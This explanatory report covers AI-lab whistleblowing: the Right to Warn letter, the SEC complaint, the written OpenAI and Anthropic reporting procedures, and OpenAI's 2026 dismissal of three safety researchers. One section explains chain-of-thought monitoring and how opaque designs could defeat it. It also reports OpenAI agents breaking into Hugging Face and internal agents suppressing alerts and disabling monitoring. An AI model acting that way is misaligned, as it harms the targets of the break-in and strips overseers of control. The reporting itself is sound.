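Eleven of the signatories were current or former OpenAI employees. Five of them, all former employees, gave their names: Kokotajlo, Jacob Hilton, William Saunders, Carroll Wainwright and Daniel Ziegler. The four who were still at the company signed anonymously, and Kokotajlo said that current staff feared retaliation. The other two signatories were a current and a former employee of Google DeepMind, both named. Three prominent AI scientists, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, endorsed the letter.

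OpenAI replied that it agreed rigorous debate was crucial and that staff could already use an anonymous "integrity hotline".

### Confidential information and vague warnings

A company would find it hard to accept a right to publish confidential information, because its employees would then decide for themselves when to break their contracts. In *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*, Saunders answered this concern by separating trade secrets from other confidential information. He defined trade secrets as details of how a system works that would let another organisation copy it. Confidential information is much broader and can include any internal discussion. If managers openly said they did not care whether their AI made fair decisions, an employee could repeat this without helping a competitor.

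This distinction is useful, but it doesn't cover information that would help an attacker rather than a competitor. The signatories accepted that people should avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily, which would rule out most careless leaks. However, they made an explicit exception for intellectual property but not for hazardous information. Saunders acknowledged that the principles were not fully precise and would need more detail in a law or policy.

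It is also unclear who would decide that the internal process had failed. In Saunders's example, a company promises an answer within 30 days, the employee hears nothing, and she goes to a reporter with as little confidential information as possible. That case is easy to judge, but an employee might instead receive a prompt, detailed answer that she thinks is wrong, as often happens in technical disagreements. Saunders wrote that nobody should need to go public if the process is fair and responsive, but the employee and the company may disagree about whether it was.

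Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* (2024) criticised the signatories for failing to connect their general fears to particular products and decisions, and for saying little about what safe development would involve. It found only one specific complaint in the New York Times coverage, which came from Kokotajlo. He said that in 2022 Microsoft had tested in India a version of Bing that some OpenAI employees believed contained the unreleased GPT-4. He had heard that Microsoft did this without approval from the companies' joint safety board, and that the board did nothing when it found out. Microsoft denied using any OpenAI model in the tests.

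In an August 2024 letter to Altman, lawmakers wrote that Microsoft had since reversed its denial and admitted that an early version of GPT-4 was used in India before the safety board approved it (Office of Senator Warren, 2024). The one claim that outsiders could check was therefore largely right, although this does not establish what the board did afterwards.

The signatories responded to the charge of vagueness mainly by saying that their agreements prevented them from disclosing more. By June OpenAI had dropped most of the non-disparagement clauses, but confidentiality agreements still applied, so this response was reasonable for anyone whose evidence was internal. It does not explain why they said so little about what safer development would look like, which they could have described without revealing anything confidential. However, their proposals do not depend on whether their fears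 were correct, because a board needs a way to hear about a suspected danger before anyone knows whether it is real.

### The complaint to the Securities and Exchange Commission

In July 2024 OpenAI whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US agency that enforces investor protection law. They relied on Rule 21F-17(a), which forbids impeding anyone from communicating directly with SEC staff about a possible securities law violation, including by enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The rule applies to both private and publicly traded companies, and the SEC can act against the wording of a contract without showing that it stopped anyone from reporting.

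The whistleblowers alleged four violations in OpenAI's agreements with staff:

- The non-disparagement clauses made no exception for reporting securities violations to the SEC.
- Employees needed the company's consent before they disclosed confidential information to federal authorities.
- Employees had to keep agreements confidential even though the agreements themselves violated securities law.
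- Employees had to give up the payments that Congress created to encourage people to report.

One whistleblower said the contracts signaled that OpenAI did not want employees talking to federal regulators, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Whistleblowers*. OpenAI responded that its whistleblower policy safeguarded the right to make protected disclosures and that it had already removed non-disparagement terms. Kwon told senators at the end of July that the employee handbook allowed reports to any government agency.

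The lawmakers who wrote to Altman in August asked which document would prevail if the handbook and an employment agreement conflicted. If one allows employees to speak out and the other forbids it, they may well stay silent. The whistleblowers wanted the SEC to act even if OpenAI had since reformed its contracts, to deter other companies from imposing similar restrictions. The SEC does not appear to have announced a decision.

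The rule suited OpenAI's contracts, but it offers little protection for reporting most safety concerns. It protects people who report that a company misled investors about a model's dangers, but not those who report only the dangers.

### Which demands companies have met

OpenAI has met most of the demand about criticism and equity by releasing former staff from non-disparagement terms and promising to leave vested equity alone. Anthropic's promise about non-disparagement terms and public safety concerns partly meets the same demand. Former OpenAI employees have since criticised the company openly. Fortune (2025) reported that twelve of them asked a federal judge in April 2025 for permission to support part of Elon Musk's case against the company, which they accused of abandoning its nonprofit roots. Saunders complained that OpenAI had not made clear whether it might still stop critics from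 selling their shares.

The companies have only partly met the letter's call for anonymous reporting. OpenAI opened its hotline in March 2024, before the letter, and published its reporting policy that October. Anthropic followed about a year later. The signatories wanted concerns to go to regulators and an independent organisation as well, so that staff would not have to trust the company. Saunders said that a hotline reaching a single director who can identify the caller, for example, should not count. Transformer noted in late 2025 that OpenAI's channels ran through its legal team, which would also have to defend the company. OpenAI had not committed to publishing how often staff used them. Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet, did not respond when Transformer asked whether they would publish their policies.

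Whether companies now support open criticism is harder to judge, because it depends on how managers treat current employees. The question came up again in 2026, when OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers.

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has adopted a general promise to protect staff who publish confidential information after internal channels fail. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with some bipartisan support. Transformer wrote later that year that new federal protections were unlikely to pass soon, because the Trump administration was focused on preventing states from regulating AI.

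## The written procedures for raising concerns at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI and Anthropic have both published rules for employees raising concerns internally. OpenAI accepts almost all concerns about the safety of its models but gives most of them only a light review. Anthropic's published rules cover only suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), but they commit the company to investigating every report.

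### OpenAI's first policy

Under OpenAI's three-page *Raising Concerns Policy* (2024), employees who reported misconduct could expect an investigation. OpenAI referred objections to business or policy decisions, such as product launches, to the team in charge of that subject. A researcher's objection that a launch was unsafe might therefore have gone to the people who had planned it.

OpenAI's earlier policy set no deadlines, and the company decided case by case whether to tell employees the outcome. OpenAI also asked employees not to investigate concerns themselves. That is sensible in a fraud case, where an amateur investigator could alert the culprit, but a safety researcher would normally check a doubtful result by running another test. OpenAI dropped the request when it rewrote the policy.

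### Two tracks since January 2026

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) separates misconduct from "AI Safety Concerns". Misconduct mainly means violations of the law or a company policy. An AI safety concern is any good-faith concern that OpenAI's technology could harm customers, other people or society. Examples include weak protection against known misuse, new risks from a model's capabilities, and gaps in red-teaming, in which experts attack a model to find its flaws.

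An OpenAI employee can report misconduct to a manager, to compliance, legal or human resources staff, to security investigators, or to the Integrity Line, which accepts anonymous reports. OpenAI aims to acknowledge the report within two business days. After checking for conflicts of interest, it assigns an investigator, who collects documents, interviews the people involved and tries to establish whether anyone broke a law or policy. The investigator discusses the findings with human resources and others who need to know, then agrees on the outcome with "the appropriate manager". OpenAI promises the employee an update within 30 days unless there are extenuating circumstances, and it may notify the board's Audit Committee if the allegation is serious.

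OpenAI prefers staff to raise safety concerns in ordinary discussions about research and launches, because judging such concerns takes a lot of context. But an employee can go to Compliance or the Integrity Line at any time. Compliance then consults subject experts, and together they consider whether the right people are making the decision in question, or have made it, with enough information. They may conclude that the right people were involved and leave the decision alone, or they may pass the concern to senior leadership, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI says this process "is not considered a formal investigation".

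OpenAI sets no deadline for reviewing a safety concern. Compliance tells the employee when the review is over and communicates the outcome "to the extent appropriate".

There is a reasonable case for treating the two kinds of concern differently. An investigator can find out whether a manager deleted a failed test, but whether a test was demanding enough is a scientific judgement, and a compliance officer who overruled the scientists might easily make things worse. However, the right committee can read the right reports and still be wrong, and a review that looks mainly at who decided and what they knew may miss this. OpenAI's policy does not require the decision-makers to answer the objection in writing, although that would test their reasoning without giving Compliance the final word.

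### Breaches of OpenAI's safety framework

OpenAI's 2026 policy lists noncompliance with the Preparedness Framework as an example of a safety concern. Its examples of misconduct include breaches of the company's own AI safety policies only if they are intentional, a condition that was absent from the 2024 policy. If an employee reports that a team skipped a required test by mistake, the report may therefore get the lighter review, whereas under the 2024 policy OpenAI would have promised an investigation.

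The text is not entirely clear, because OpenAI's general definition of misconduct still covers any violation of company policy, and the company encourages staff to report when unsure. But intent is a poor test for whether to investigate, because finding out whether someone acted on purpose often takes an investigation.

### Anthropic's procedure for breaches of the RSP

Anthropic published its policy on reporting RSP breaches in December 2025 and revised it in February 2026. *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (AIWI, 2025) describes the first version, which was written for employees and board members but also seemed to cover research partners and organisations that evaluate Anthropic's models. They could report anonymously through NAVEX, an outside service. Separate policies, which Anthropic had not published, covered violations of law and other misconduct.

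Anthropic distinguishes informal questions about a possible breach from formal reports. An employee may prefer to start with a question, but the company's duties under the RSP begin when it receives a report. Anthropic promises to investigate each report promptly, correct any problem it confirms, and document the report and its findings. Every quarter it updates the board on these reports, including those it could not substantiate. If it confirms a breach that involves a material safety risk, it must notify the board promptly and may also tell the public.

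The quarterly updates are an advantage over OpenAI's safety track, where the directors may hear about a concern only if Compliance escalates it. Anthropic's directors should also hear about reports that executives rejected, so they could notice if several employees had complained about the same thing.

In the December version, according to AIWI, reports went to the Responsible Scaling Officer, then Jared Kaplan. Reports about the officer himself went to Anthropic's president. The current RSP, version 3.4 of July 2026, requires that staff have a choice of recipients, including the officer and at least one executive who does not report to him. If a report concerns the officer's conduct, at least one recipient must be a board member.

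The December arrangement would not meet the first requirement, because it sent most reports to one recipient. It could meet the second, since the president, Daniela Amodei, is also a director. But she is a co-founder and the CEO's sister, so an employee might not see her as independent. Anthropic presents the RSP's terms as commitments, so an employee could cite them if the reporting procedure offered only one recipient.

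Who receives a report matters because the officer also approves releases and decides how to interpret the RSP, so a report may concern his own decisions. The RSP has no equivalent rule for reports about the CEO.

The main terms compare as follows, with Anthropic's taken from the July 2026 RSP:

| | OpenAI: misconduct | OpenAI: safety concerns | Anthropic: RSP breaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Violations of law or company policy | Any good-faith concern that its technology could cause harm | Possible noncompliance with the RSP |
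| Recipients | Managers, Compliance, HR, Legal, security investigators, Integrity Line | Colleagues and managers, Compliance, Integrity Line | Responsible Scaling Officer or another executive; a director if the report concerns the officer |
| Anonymous reports | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Who examines it | Usually Compliance, Employee Relations or a security team | Compliance, with subject experts | Anthropic; no team named |
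| Deadlines | Aim to acknowledge in 2 business days; update within 30 days | None | "Promptly" |
| Board | Audit Committee, depending on seriousness | Safety and Security Committee, if Compliance escalates | Quarterly updates; prompt notice of confirmed breaches with material risk |
| Appeal | None | None | None |

### A weak test that broke no rule

Suppose a model breaks into 19 of 40 simulated company networks, below the warning level of 25. One researcher thinks the networks were much better defended than most real ones, so the score makes the model look safer than it is. Nobody has broken a rule, because no rule specifies how well defended the networks should be.

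At OpenAI, a dissenting safety researcher would first argue her case with the testers and her manager. If that failed, she could go to Compliance or use the Integrity Line. Her objection qualifies as a safety concern even though she accuses nobody of misconduct, so OpenAI promises not to retaliate against her if she raises it in good faith.

Compliance would then consider whether the right people had enough information. This wording helps her, since she is arguing that a score from untypical networks does not provide enough information. But much depends on which experts Compliance consults. OpenAI does not require them to be independent of the test, and those who know most about it are probably the people who designed it. They might persuade Compliance that the Safety Advisory Group had already considered the problem, which could end the review. If Compliance escalated the concern, it might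 go to that same group, whose decision she is disputing.

At Anthropic, she has no obvious breach to report. She could argue that an unrealistic test falls short of Anthropic's promise in the RSP to put "significant effort" into investigating the case for risk. The Responsible Scaling Officer would probably treat this as a question of interpreting the RSP, which is his job.

She would do better to comment on the draft of the next Risk Report, because the directors receive staff comments. But Anthropic publishes these reports every three to six months, not with each new model, so customers might already be using the model by the time anyone asked for her opinion. Anthropic publishes a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, but the RSP sets out the feedback procedure only for Risk Reports.

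Anthropic's whistleblowing policy may give her another route. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, Anthropic said the policy covered credible safety concerns even when they involved no breach of a specific policy. The institute published the answers in *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025). The whistleblowing policy is wider than the one on RSP breaches, but Anthropic had not published it, so outsiders could not tell who would examine her objection or what they would have to do about it.

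Under the written procedures, the researcher has clearer protection at OpenAI but a better chance at Anthropic of getting her argument to the directors. An employee who found an accidental breach of the safety framework would be better off at Anthropic, which has to investigate it.

### Retaliation and anonymity

OpenAI defines retaliation broadly, including not only dismissal and demotion but also reducing a person's responsibilities and deliberately isolating them. The definition excludes "honest feedback or performance management". An employer needs some exception like this, since people who have raised concerns can also do their jobs badly. But a manager who resents a complaint can call the punishment performance management, and OpenAI offers no way to tell the difference. An investigator could compare the employee's reviews from before and after the complaint, or look at how the manager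 treated colleagues with similar results.

OpenAI's policy treats retaliation as misconduct. If the researcher's manager demoted her for objecting to the test, she could ask for an investigation, and OpenAI might contact her 30 to 45 days after the investigation ended to check for further retaliation. The policy would therefore entitle her to a fuller inquiry into her demotion than into the test.

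Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy does not define retaliation. It does require that non-disparagement clauses leave people free to raise safety concerns and to reveal that the clause exists. The freedom to reveal the clause addresses the kind of secrecy that kept OpenAI's old exit agreements out of public view. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute in late 2025 that its confidentiality clauses could limit some public disclosures, but not reports to regulators.

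Both companies allow anonymous reports. OpenAI says it has no access to Integrity Line data that would identify the reporter, but can send follow-up questions through the line. In the European Union, it also promises not to disclose a reporter's identity beyond authorised staff without consent, unless the law requires it. Its general policy does not mention consent, but limits the information to people who need to know. These measures give little protection to someone on a small team. If only four people know how the testers built the networks, a detailed criticism will probably reveal who wrote it.

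### Reports to authorities and to the press

OpenAI's staff may take a concern to an outside authority, such as Congress, a regulator or the California attorney general, without telling the company first. OpenAI promises not to retaliate if they do so in good faith. In 2024 the company said only that it did not prohibit such reports, so the new promise is an improvement.

The list does not include journalists, and OpenAI treats leaks to the media as misconduct. It notes, however, that European Union law may protect public disclosure in limited cases, such as when an authority has failed to act or the danger is imminent. In a statement published with the new policy, OpenAI (2026) wrote that it still distinguishes between raising concerns and revealing trade secrets, because its technology has implications for national security. National security is a weak reason to stop an employee from saying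 publicly that a test was too short, but saying so could still breach her confidentiality agreement.

### AIWI's assessment

AIWI reviewed OpenAI's 2024 policy with a group of lawyers and whistleblowing specialists and sent its recommendations to the company. OpenAI replied that it was already revising the policy. In *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), AIWI judged that the new version wholly or partly addressed eight of its 13 recommendations, including three of the five it considered critical. AIWI called the new version the most comprehensive policy from any company developing the most advanced models.

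AIWI praised the separate category for safety concerns and the larger role for Compliance, which partly addresses the legal team's conflict of interest. It also welcomed the new deadlines, but OpenAI includes them only in its procedure for misconduct, so they are less useful to safety researchers than they seem.

AIWI found several gaps:

- An employee who disagrees with the outcome has no appeal and no direct route to the Safety and Security Committee.
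- It is unclear how independent Compliance is from executives, the legal team and human resources.
- OpenAI does not commit to measuring how well the system works, or to reporting on its use.
- The promise not to retaliate may not be legally enforceable where no statute applies, and OpenAI might use attorney-client privilege to withhold its discussions of a report from a court.

AIWI also thought that the policy omitted some duties under California's AI law, such as monthly updates to the person who made the report.

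For safety concerns, the lack of an appeal is probably the most serious gap in OpenAI's policy. Misconduct investigators have to look for evidence that someone broke a rule, and another investigator could check their work. In a safety review, Compliance and the experts it chooses can decide that a concern needs no further attention, and the policy gives the employee no way to ask anyone else to look at it. OpenAI could fix this fairly easily by letting the employee send a short written objection to the board committee after a review ends.

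AIWI assessed the text of the policy, so OpenAI may have some of these safeguards in practice. But employees deciding whether to speak up cannot rely on safeguards they don't know about.

AIWI thought Anthropic had done better on monitoring. Anthropic was the first company of its kind to commit publicly to checking how well its reporting policy worked, through continuous monitoring and internal and external reviews. The RSP also requires an outside organisation to check roughly once a year whether Anthropic followed the main procedures it had promised. That review could reveal that Anthropic had ignored a report, but it covers only procedure, so the reviewer need not consider whether Anthropic reached the right conclusion.

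### Policies at other companies

In late 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, the maker of the Grok models, answered the Future of Life Institute's questions about whistleblowing. All four said they protected people who reported in good faith, and that the staff who handled reports could investigate senior managers and hire outside experts without approval. Z.ai, a Chinese developer, skipped the questions.

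The companies' answers differed on what employees could report. Anthropic and Google DeepMind selected every category on the institute's list, including safety concerns that involve no policy violation and misleading statements to regulators or the public. OpenAI selected all except misleading statements. xAI's policy explicitly covered only violations of the law, which would exclude most technical disagreements about safety.

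Google DeepMind reported the most complete deadlines: an acknowledgement within 7 days, an update within 30 and an outcome within 90, with the right to go to regulators or other outside parties if the company missed them. OpenAI, which had not yet revised its policy, reported none, and neither did xAI. No company said its policy specified remedies for retaliation, such as compensation or reinstatement. Without such remedies, a policy that threatens to discipline managers may deter some retaliation, but it does little for an employee who has already lost her job.

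The institute asked the companies to choose from a list of answers on whether they protected disclosures to outside parties, such as regulators, accredited journalists and civil society groups. OpenAI chose "full" protection, but its note mentioned only government agencies. Anthropic and Google DeepMind also chose "full", but without a published policy it is hard to know whether they meant to include journalists.

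Google DeepMind counted Google's public code of conduct as a published whistleblowing policy. The Future of Life Institute disagreed, although it noted that the code forbids retaliation. Meta's code of conduct refers to a whistleblower policy that the public cannot access. The institute found no public policy at the Chinese developers Z.ai and DeepSeek. Alibaba's code of ethics tells staff to report concerns to a compliance officer and promises not to retaliate against them.

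The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) placed xAI, Meta and the three Chinese companies it assessed in a lower tier, with major gaps in areas such as whistleblowing policy. xAI, DeepSeek, Alibaba and the French company Mistral did not respond to the institute's survey for the summer 2026 edition, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*.

### Whether employees use the channels

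Staff could distrust even an excellent policy too much to use it. The number of reports would help show whether they use it, especially if the company also published how many reports were anonymous, how many it confirmed, and how many of the people who made them later complained of retaliation. A low number alone could mean either that staff had few concerns or that they were afraid to raise them. AIWI noted that Anthropic had informally shared some information about use of its channel during METR's review of the RSP, and urged the company to publish such information regularly.

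AIWI also claims that many employees do not know their company's reporting system exists until it is too late, but gives no figure. AIWI and Coventry University have invited staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta to complete an anonymous survey about what they know of these systems and what stops them from speaking up. The results could show which fears are common, but they will not show which company's staff trust their system most, because respondents need not name their employer and AIWI does not plan to compare companies.

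Lawyers who represent whistleblowers often distrust internal channels. The National Whistleblower Center, a US nonprofit, advises people to generally avoid them, particularly when company lawyers handle the reports. AIWI cites a figure that 95 percent of the retaliation cases documented by the US Securities and Exchange Commission involved people who had first reported internally. The figure is evidence that internal reporting can be dangerous, but it doesn't measure how dangerous, because it leaves out everyone who reported internally and suffered no harm. Most people who report anything also start inside their organisation, so most victims of retaliation would have reported internally first even if internal reports were no riskier than external ones.

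Some employees go to journalists instead. AIWI identified 16 cases between March 2025 and February 2026 in which insiders at AI and technology companies raised concerns anonymously through the press. Six involved OpenAI and five involved xAI. The evidence is too weak to support AIWI's conclusion that in every case the internal channels did not exist for that concern, were inadequate, or were part of the problem. AIWI worked from public sources and did not contact the companies, and it is hard to know what an anonymous source had tried before calling a reporter. The number of cases per company also depends on how many people work there and how closely journalists follow it.

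In one of the cases, which is very similar to the example of the weak test, insiders said in April 2025 that OpenAI had cut the time for safety evaluations of its main models from months to days, and had tested earlier versions instead of the ones it released. Under the policy at the time, OpenAI could have treated this as a complaint about a business decision and referred it to the team responsible. Since January 2026, the same employees have been able to ask Compliance to review it, which gives them a better reason to try the internal route first.

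Employees' willingness to raise concerns will depend partly on whether they believe they can stay anonymous. According to another of AIWI's cases, by February 2026 OpenAI's security team had built a version of ChatGPT with access to internal Slack messages, documents and email, and used it to work out which employees had seen information that later appeared in the news. The case concerns leaks to the press, and there is no sign that OpenAI has used the tool on reports to its Integrity Line. But in 2024 OpenAI explicitly prohibited its staff from trying to identify anyone who used the line anonymously, and the general terms of the 2026 policy omit that prohibition.

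## OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in 2026

In January 2026 OpenAI promised not to retaliate against staff who raise safety concerns in good faith. Around 1 October it dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. OpenAI says they mishandled sensitive information. The three deny this and say the company punished them for speaking out about safety or for working with outside researchers.

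### Written reasoning as a safety check

In late 2024 OpenAI released its first reasoning model, which writes out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before it answers. A person or another AI model can read these steps for signs that the model plans to cheat or deceive someone. In 2025, before they joined OpenAI, Balesni and Korbak led a paper arguing that developers should preserve this way of checking models. Wang and leaders from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta were co-authors, according to *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal article in Hindustan Times.

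The check works only if the model does the important part of its reasoning in writing. A model with a different architecture could work through many steps as numbers inside the network and write down few of them. It might perform better, but its supervisors could read less of its reasoning.

Even ordinary written reasoning is an incomplete record, because a model can leave things out, but it can still be useful. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI's researchers used the agents' written reasoning to find out what had happened. In October, OpenAI reported that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*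 (2026).

A company that keeps its models' reasoning readable could fall behind a rival that does not. Balesni therefore wanted AI companies to agree not to use designs that hide that reasoning, and he could hardly promote such an agreement without talking to people outside OpenAI. But a model's architecture is one of the secrets AI companies guard most closely. When Anthropic gave METR's staff access similar to that of its own employees, it told employees not to share model architectures with METR's staff. The three researchers were therefore working on a safety problem that is difficult to discuss in detail without coming close to a trade secret.

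### From a proposal to the dismissals

That summer Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal that companies avoid the more opaque designs. Balesni posted a link to it in an OpenAI Slack channel whose two dozen members included Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist. By August Balesni and some colleagues had written a similar proposal. He says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive. He also says OpenAI authorised him to speak to Greenblatt about it, and that he then sent Greenblatt a version without company secrets.

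Korbak was in touch with Greenblatt for a different reason. OpenAI had agreed to let METR investigate the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak was the technical point of contact. METR hired Greenblatt as a contractor to help analyse the logs. Korbak says they communicated through OpenAI's Slack and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Korbak also complained internally that METR would not get enough access. OpenAI said Mia Glaese, its vice president of research and safety, wanted to prevent outside groups from seeing the company's intellectual property. METR published its report in late August.

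On 1 September The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that made it more powerful but left less of its thinking visible. Pachocki called the reporting "confused", though he too worried about a race to build models that nobody could monitor. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*, OpenAI treated the article as a possible leak and set out to find the source.

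Later in September OpenAI's security team called in the three researchers, among others, and asked the three to unlock their personal phones. Balesni says the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker and asked to see their chats with him. They found that some of the researchers had turned on disappearing messages. A week later OpenAI called the three to separate meetings, all at 2 p.m., and dismissed them. Free Press Journal dates the dismissals to 1 October, the day the Wall Street Journal first reported them.

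Greenblatt, who now works for METR, denies that he gave The Information any confidential information.

### The letter and OpenAI's statements

The three wrote to the board's Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and OpenAI's Mission Advisory Council, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026). They urged OpenAI to:

- keep its September promise to embed outside safety evaluators in the company, and not use the dismissals as an excuse to abandon it
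- preserve people's ability to monitor its most capable models
- support open discussion between its own safety researchers and those elsewhere.

They also asked for clear rules on how employees may work with outside safety organisations.

On 7 October a research leader told staff in a memo that OpenAI "strongly" agreed with the recommendations. The leader added, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns," as quoted in KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, an NPR report. On 8 October the three researchers posted their letter on X. OpenAI replied publicly on 9 October that a "thorough investigation" had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026).

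By late November, none of the three appeared to have sued OpenAI, and the board did not appear to have announced any action on the letter. California sued the company on 16 November over its safeguards and the Hugging Face attack, not the dismissals.

### What each side says

Each researcher describes a different explanation from OpenAI:

| | What the researcher says OpenAI told them | The researcher's answer | OpenAI's later comment |
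|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak | He had communicated with METR in the wrong way, through unsanctioned channels | Talking to METR was his job | It had not approved Signal, but this was not the only reason |
| Balesni | He spoke too much to outside safety organisations, which implied that he had leaked secrets | He never shared company secrets and removed sensitive details from what he sent | As for Korbak |
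| Wang | She had repeatedly accessed an executive's email | She had asked OpenAI to remove her access, and opened one sensitive email by mistake | It had no problem with the access itself |

OpenAI told NPR that all three had violated policies more than once, and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. It has also alleged a "pattern of misconduct", according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*. It has not said publicly what information they mishandled or whom this harmed.

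Parts of the two accounts are compatible. Korbak could have broken a rule about messaging apps without revealing a secret. Balesni could have removed everything he considered sensitive and still left in something that OpenAI considered confidential. The accounts conflict over OpenAI's motive and over whether anyone disclosed confidential information, which all three researchers deny.

Wang's case is the hardest to understand. OpenAI's first statement accused the three of violating policies on "accessing and handling" sensitive information, which fits a complaint about email. But if the access was acceptable, her offence must be something she did afterwards. She says she reported the incident immediately and did not share the contents of the email. OpenAI has not explained what else she did wrong.

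In its published statements, OpenAI accuses the three of mishandling information but does not claim that they were The Information's source. Many other people could have been the source. NDTV's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* reported that anyone with access to the company's code could see technical details of many projects.

The same report also makes OpenAI's explanation more plausible. In August an executive had moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to improving its security infrastructure. On 13 October the US Justice Department announced the arrest of an OpenAI engineer charged with hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room. The arrest came too late to explain the dismissals, but it shows that OpenAI had good reason to fear insiders. A company that was already tightening security might have severely punished careless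 handling of information regardless of the researchers' views on safety.

### Evidence that would decide between the accounts

OpenAI holds most of the useful records:

- **Permissions.** OpenAI's authorisation for Balesni to speak to Greenblatt, and its instructions to Korbak about METR, would show what they could discuss and whether anyone had told them which apps to use.
- **Messages.** Surviving chats could show whether the researchers shared secrets. The disappearing messages hurt both sides, because OpenAI cannot use a deleted chat to prove a leak and the researchers cannot use it to prove their innocence.
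- **Email and IT records.** These would show how often Wang opened the executive's mailbox, whether she asked to lose access nearly a year earlier, as she says, and how soon she reported the sensitive email.
- **Treatment of other staff.** If OpenAI had only warned other employees who used Signal for work, or had ignored them, its stated reason would look like a pretext. If it had dismissed people with no history of dissent for similar conduct, its account would be much more credible.
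- **The decision itself.** Messages among the people who ordered the investigation and chose the punishment might show whether they discussed the researchers' criticism.

The last two kinds of record matter most for establishing motive, because even proof that all three researchers broke a rule would not show that OpenAI dismissed them for breaking it.

A lawsuit could force OpenAI to hand over some of this evidence under a court order that protects trade secrets. Devin Kim, an early xAI employee, has sued xAI in California over his dismissal. He alleges that he had repeatedly warned its leaders about weak safeguards in the Grok chatbot, according to a law firm's article, *Former xAI Engineer Sues After Being Fired for Raising Grok Safety Concerns*. But a settlement could end such a case before the public learned much.

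### Why OpenAI may be unable to publish its reasons

OpenAI could not easily describe a leak about a model's design without confirming part of the design. If it wrongly accused a named person of misconduct, that person might sue for defamation. Anything it published could also become evidence in a claim for wrongful dismissal or warn a leaker it had not yet caught. thezvi, a critic of the company, accepts that it could have good reasons for dismissing the researchers but find them difficult to share.

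The blogger also points to OpenAI's dismissal of Leopold Aschenbrenner in 2024. Aschenbrenner said the company told him exactly which action he was fired for. He then described this explanation publicly, and it made OpenAI look worse. OpenAI may have concluded that it was safer to say less.

These reasons for not telling the public are much weaker as reasons for not telling the researchers, who already know what they sent to Greenblatt or read in an executive's inbox. Balesni invited OpenAI to write to the three directly with any specific concerns, and predicted that it would not. A lawyer may advise against a written explanation because it could help the researchers in court, but withholding it for that reason protects the company's legal position rather than its secrets.

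OpenAI could also give the full findings to directors who had no part in the decision. It is not known whether the company has done so.

### The dismissals under OpenAI's own policy

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* clearly protects what the three said inside the company in good faith. Balesni took a monitoring proposal to colleagues and leaders, and Korbak objected to the limits on METR's access.

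Their conversations with Greenblatt have much less protection. The policy protects outside reports to public authorities, but Greenblatt is a researcher at a nonprofit. OpenAI also lists unauthorised disclosure and the use of unapproved communication channels as misconduct. Korbak and Balesni therefore depended on the permission OpenAI had given them for this work.

Korbak says he used Signal to talk to Greenblatt, and OpenAI says it had not approved the app. If OpenAI's rules required an approved app for these chats, he probably broke them even if he never revealed a secret. He calls disappearing messages a "basic security best practice" in Silicon Valley. That may be true, and they do limit what a thief could read on a stolen phone, but they also prevent an employer from checking what its staff told an outsider about confidential work. OpenAI therefore had a legitimate reason to object.

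Dismissal still seems a harsh punishment for using the wrong app, particularly when OpenAI had assigned Korbak to work with METR. OpenAI says that was not the only reason. Outsiders cannot judge whether the punishment was proportionate without knowing what else OpenAI found.

The timing doesn't settle whether the dismissals were retaliation. The investigation followed The Information's article, which fits OpenAI's account, but it also came within weeks of Balesni's proposal and Korbak's complaints about METR's access, which would fit a wish to get rid of them. Both motives could have played a part, since executives who were tired of the objections might have been quicker to see a breach of trust in what was on the researchers' phones.

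Inspecting the phones creates a separate problem, because a personal phone could contain confidential messages to a regulator or a lawyer. The press accounts mention only the Signal chats, and the security team asked the researchers to unlock their phones rather than seizing them, but an employee under suspicion may not feel free to refuse. OpenAI could reduce the risk of exposing confidential messages by having an outside lawyer search the phones and pass on only the messages relevant to the leak.

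The three researchers wrote to the company's safety bodies after losing their jobs. The policy allows no appeal, and it did not require anyone to reconsider.

### The Pacing the Frontier letter

OpenAI had tolerated much open criticism from the same people. Korbak wrote on X that he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does" and very happy to be allowed to say so. Balesni, identifying himself as an OpenAI employee, put the chance of AI killing all humans at more than 10 percent.

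In July Wang signed Pacing the Frontier, an open letter in which staff at the leading AI companies called for slower development so that safety research could keep up. By her count the letter had 1,386 signatures, which she guessed was 8 to 10 percent of all employees at those companies. She and her two colleagues say she coined the term "pacing". Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic, endorsed the idea in September.

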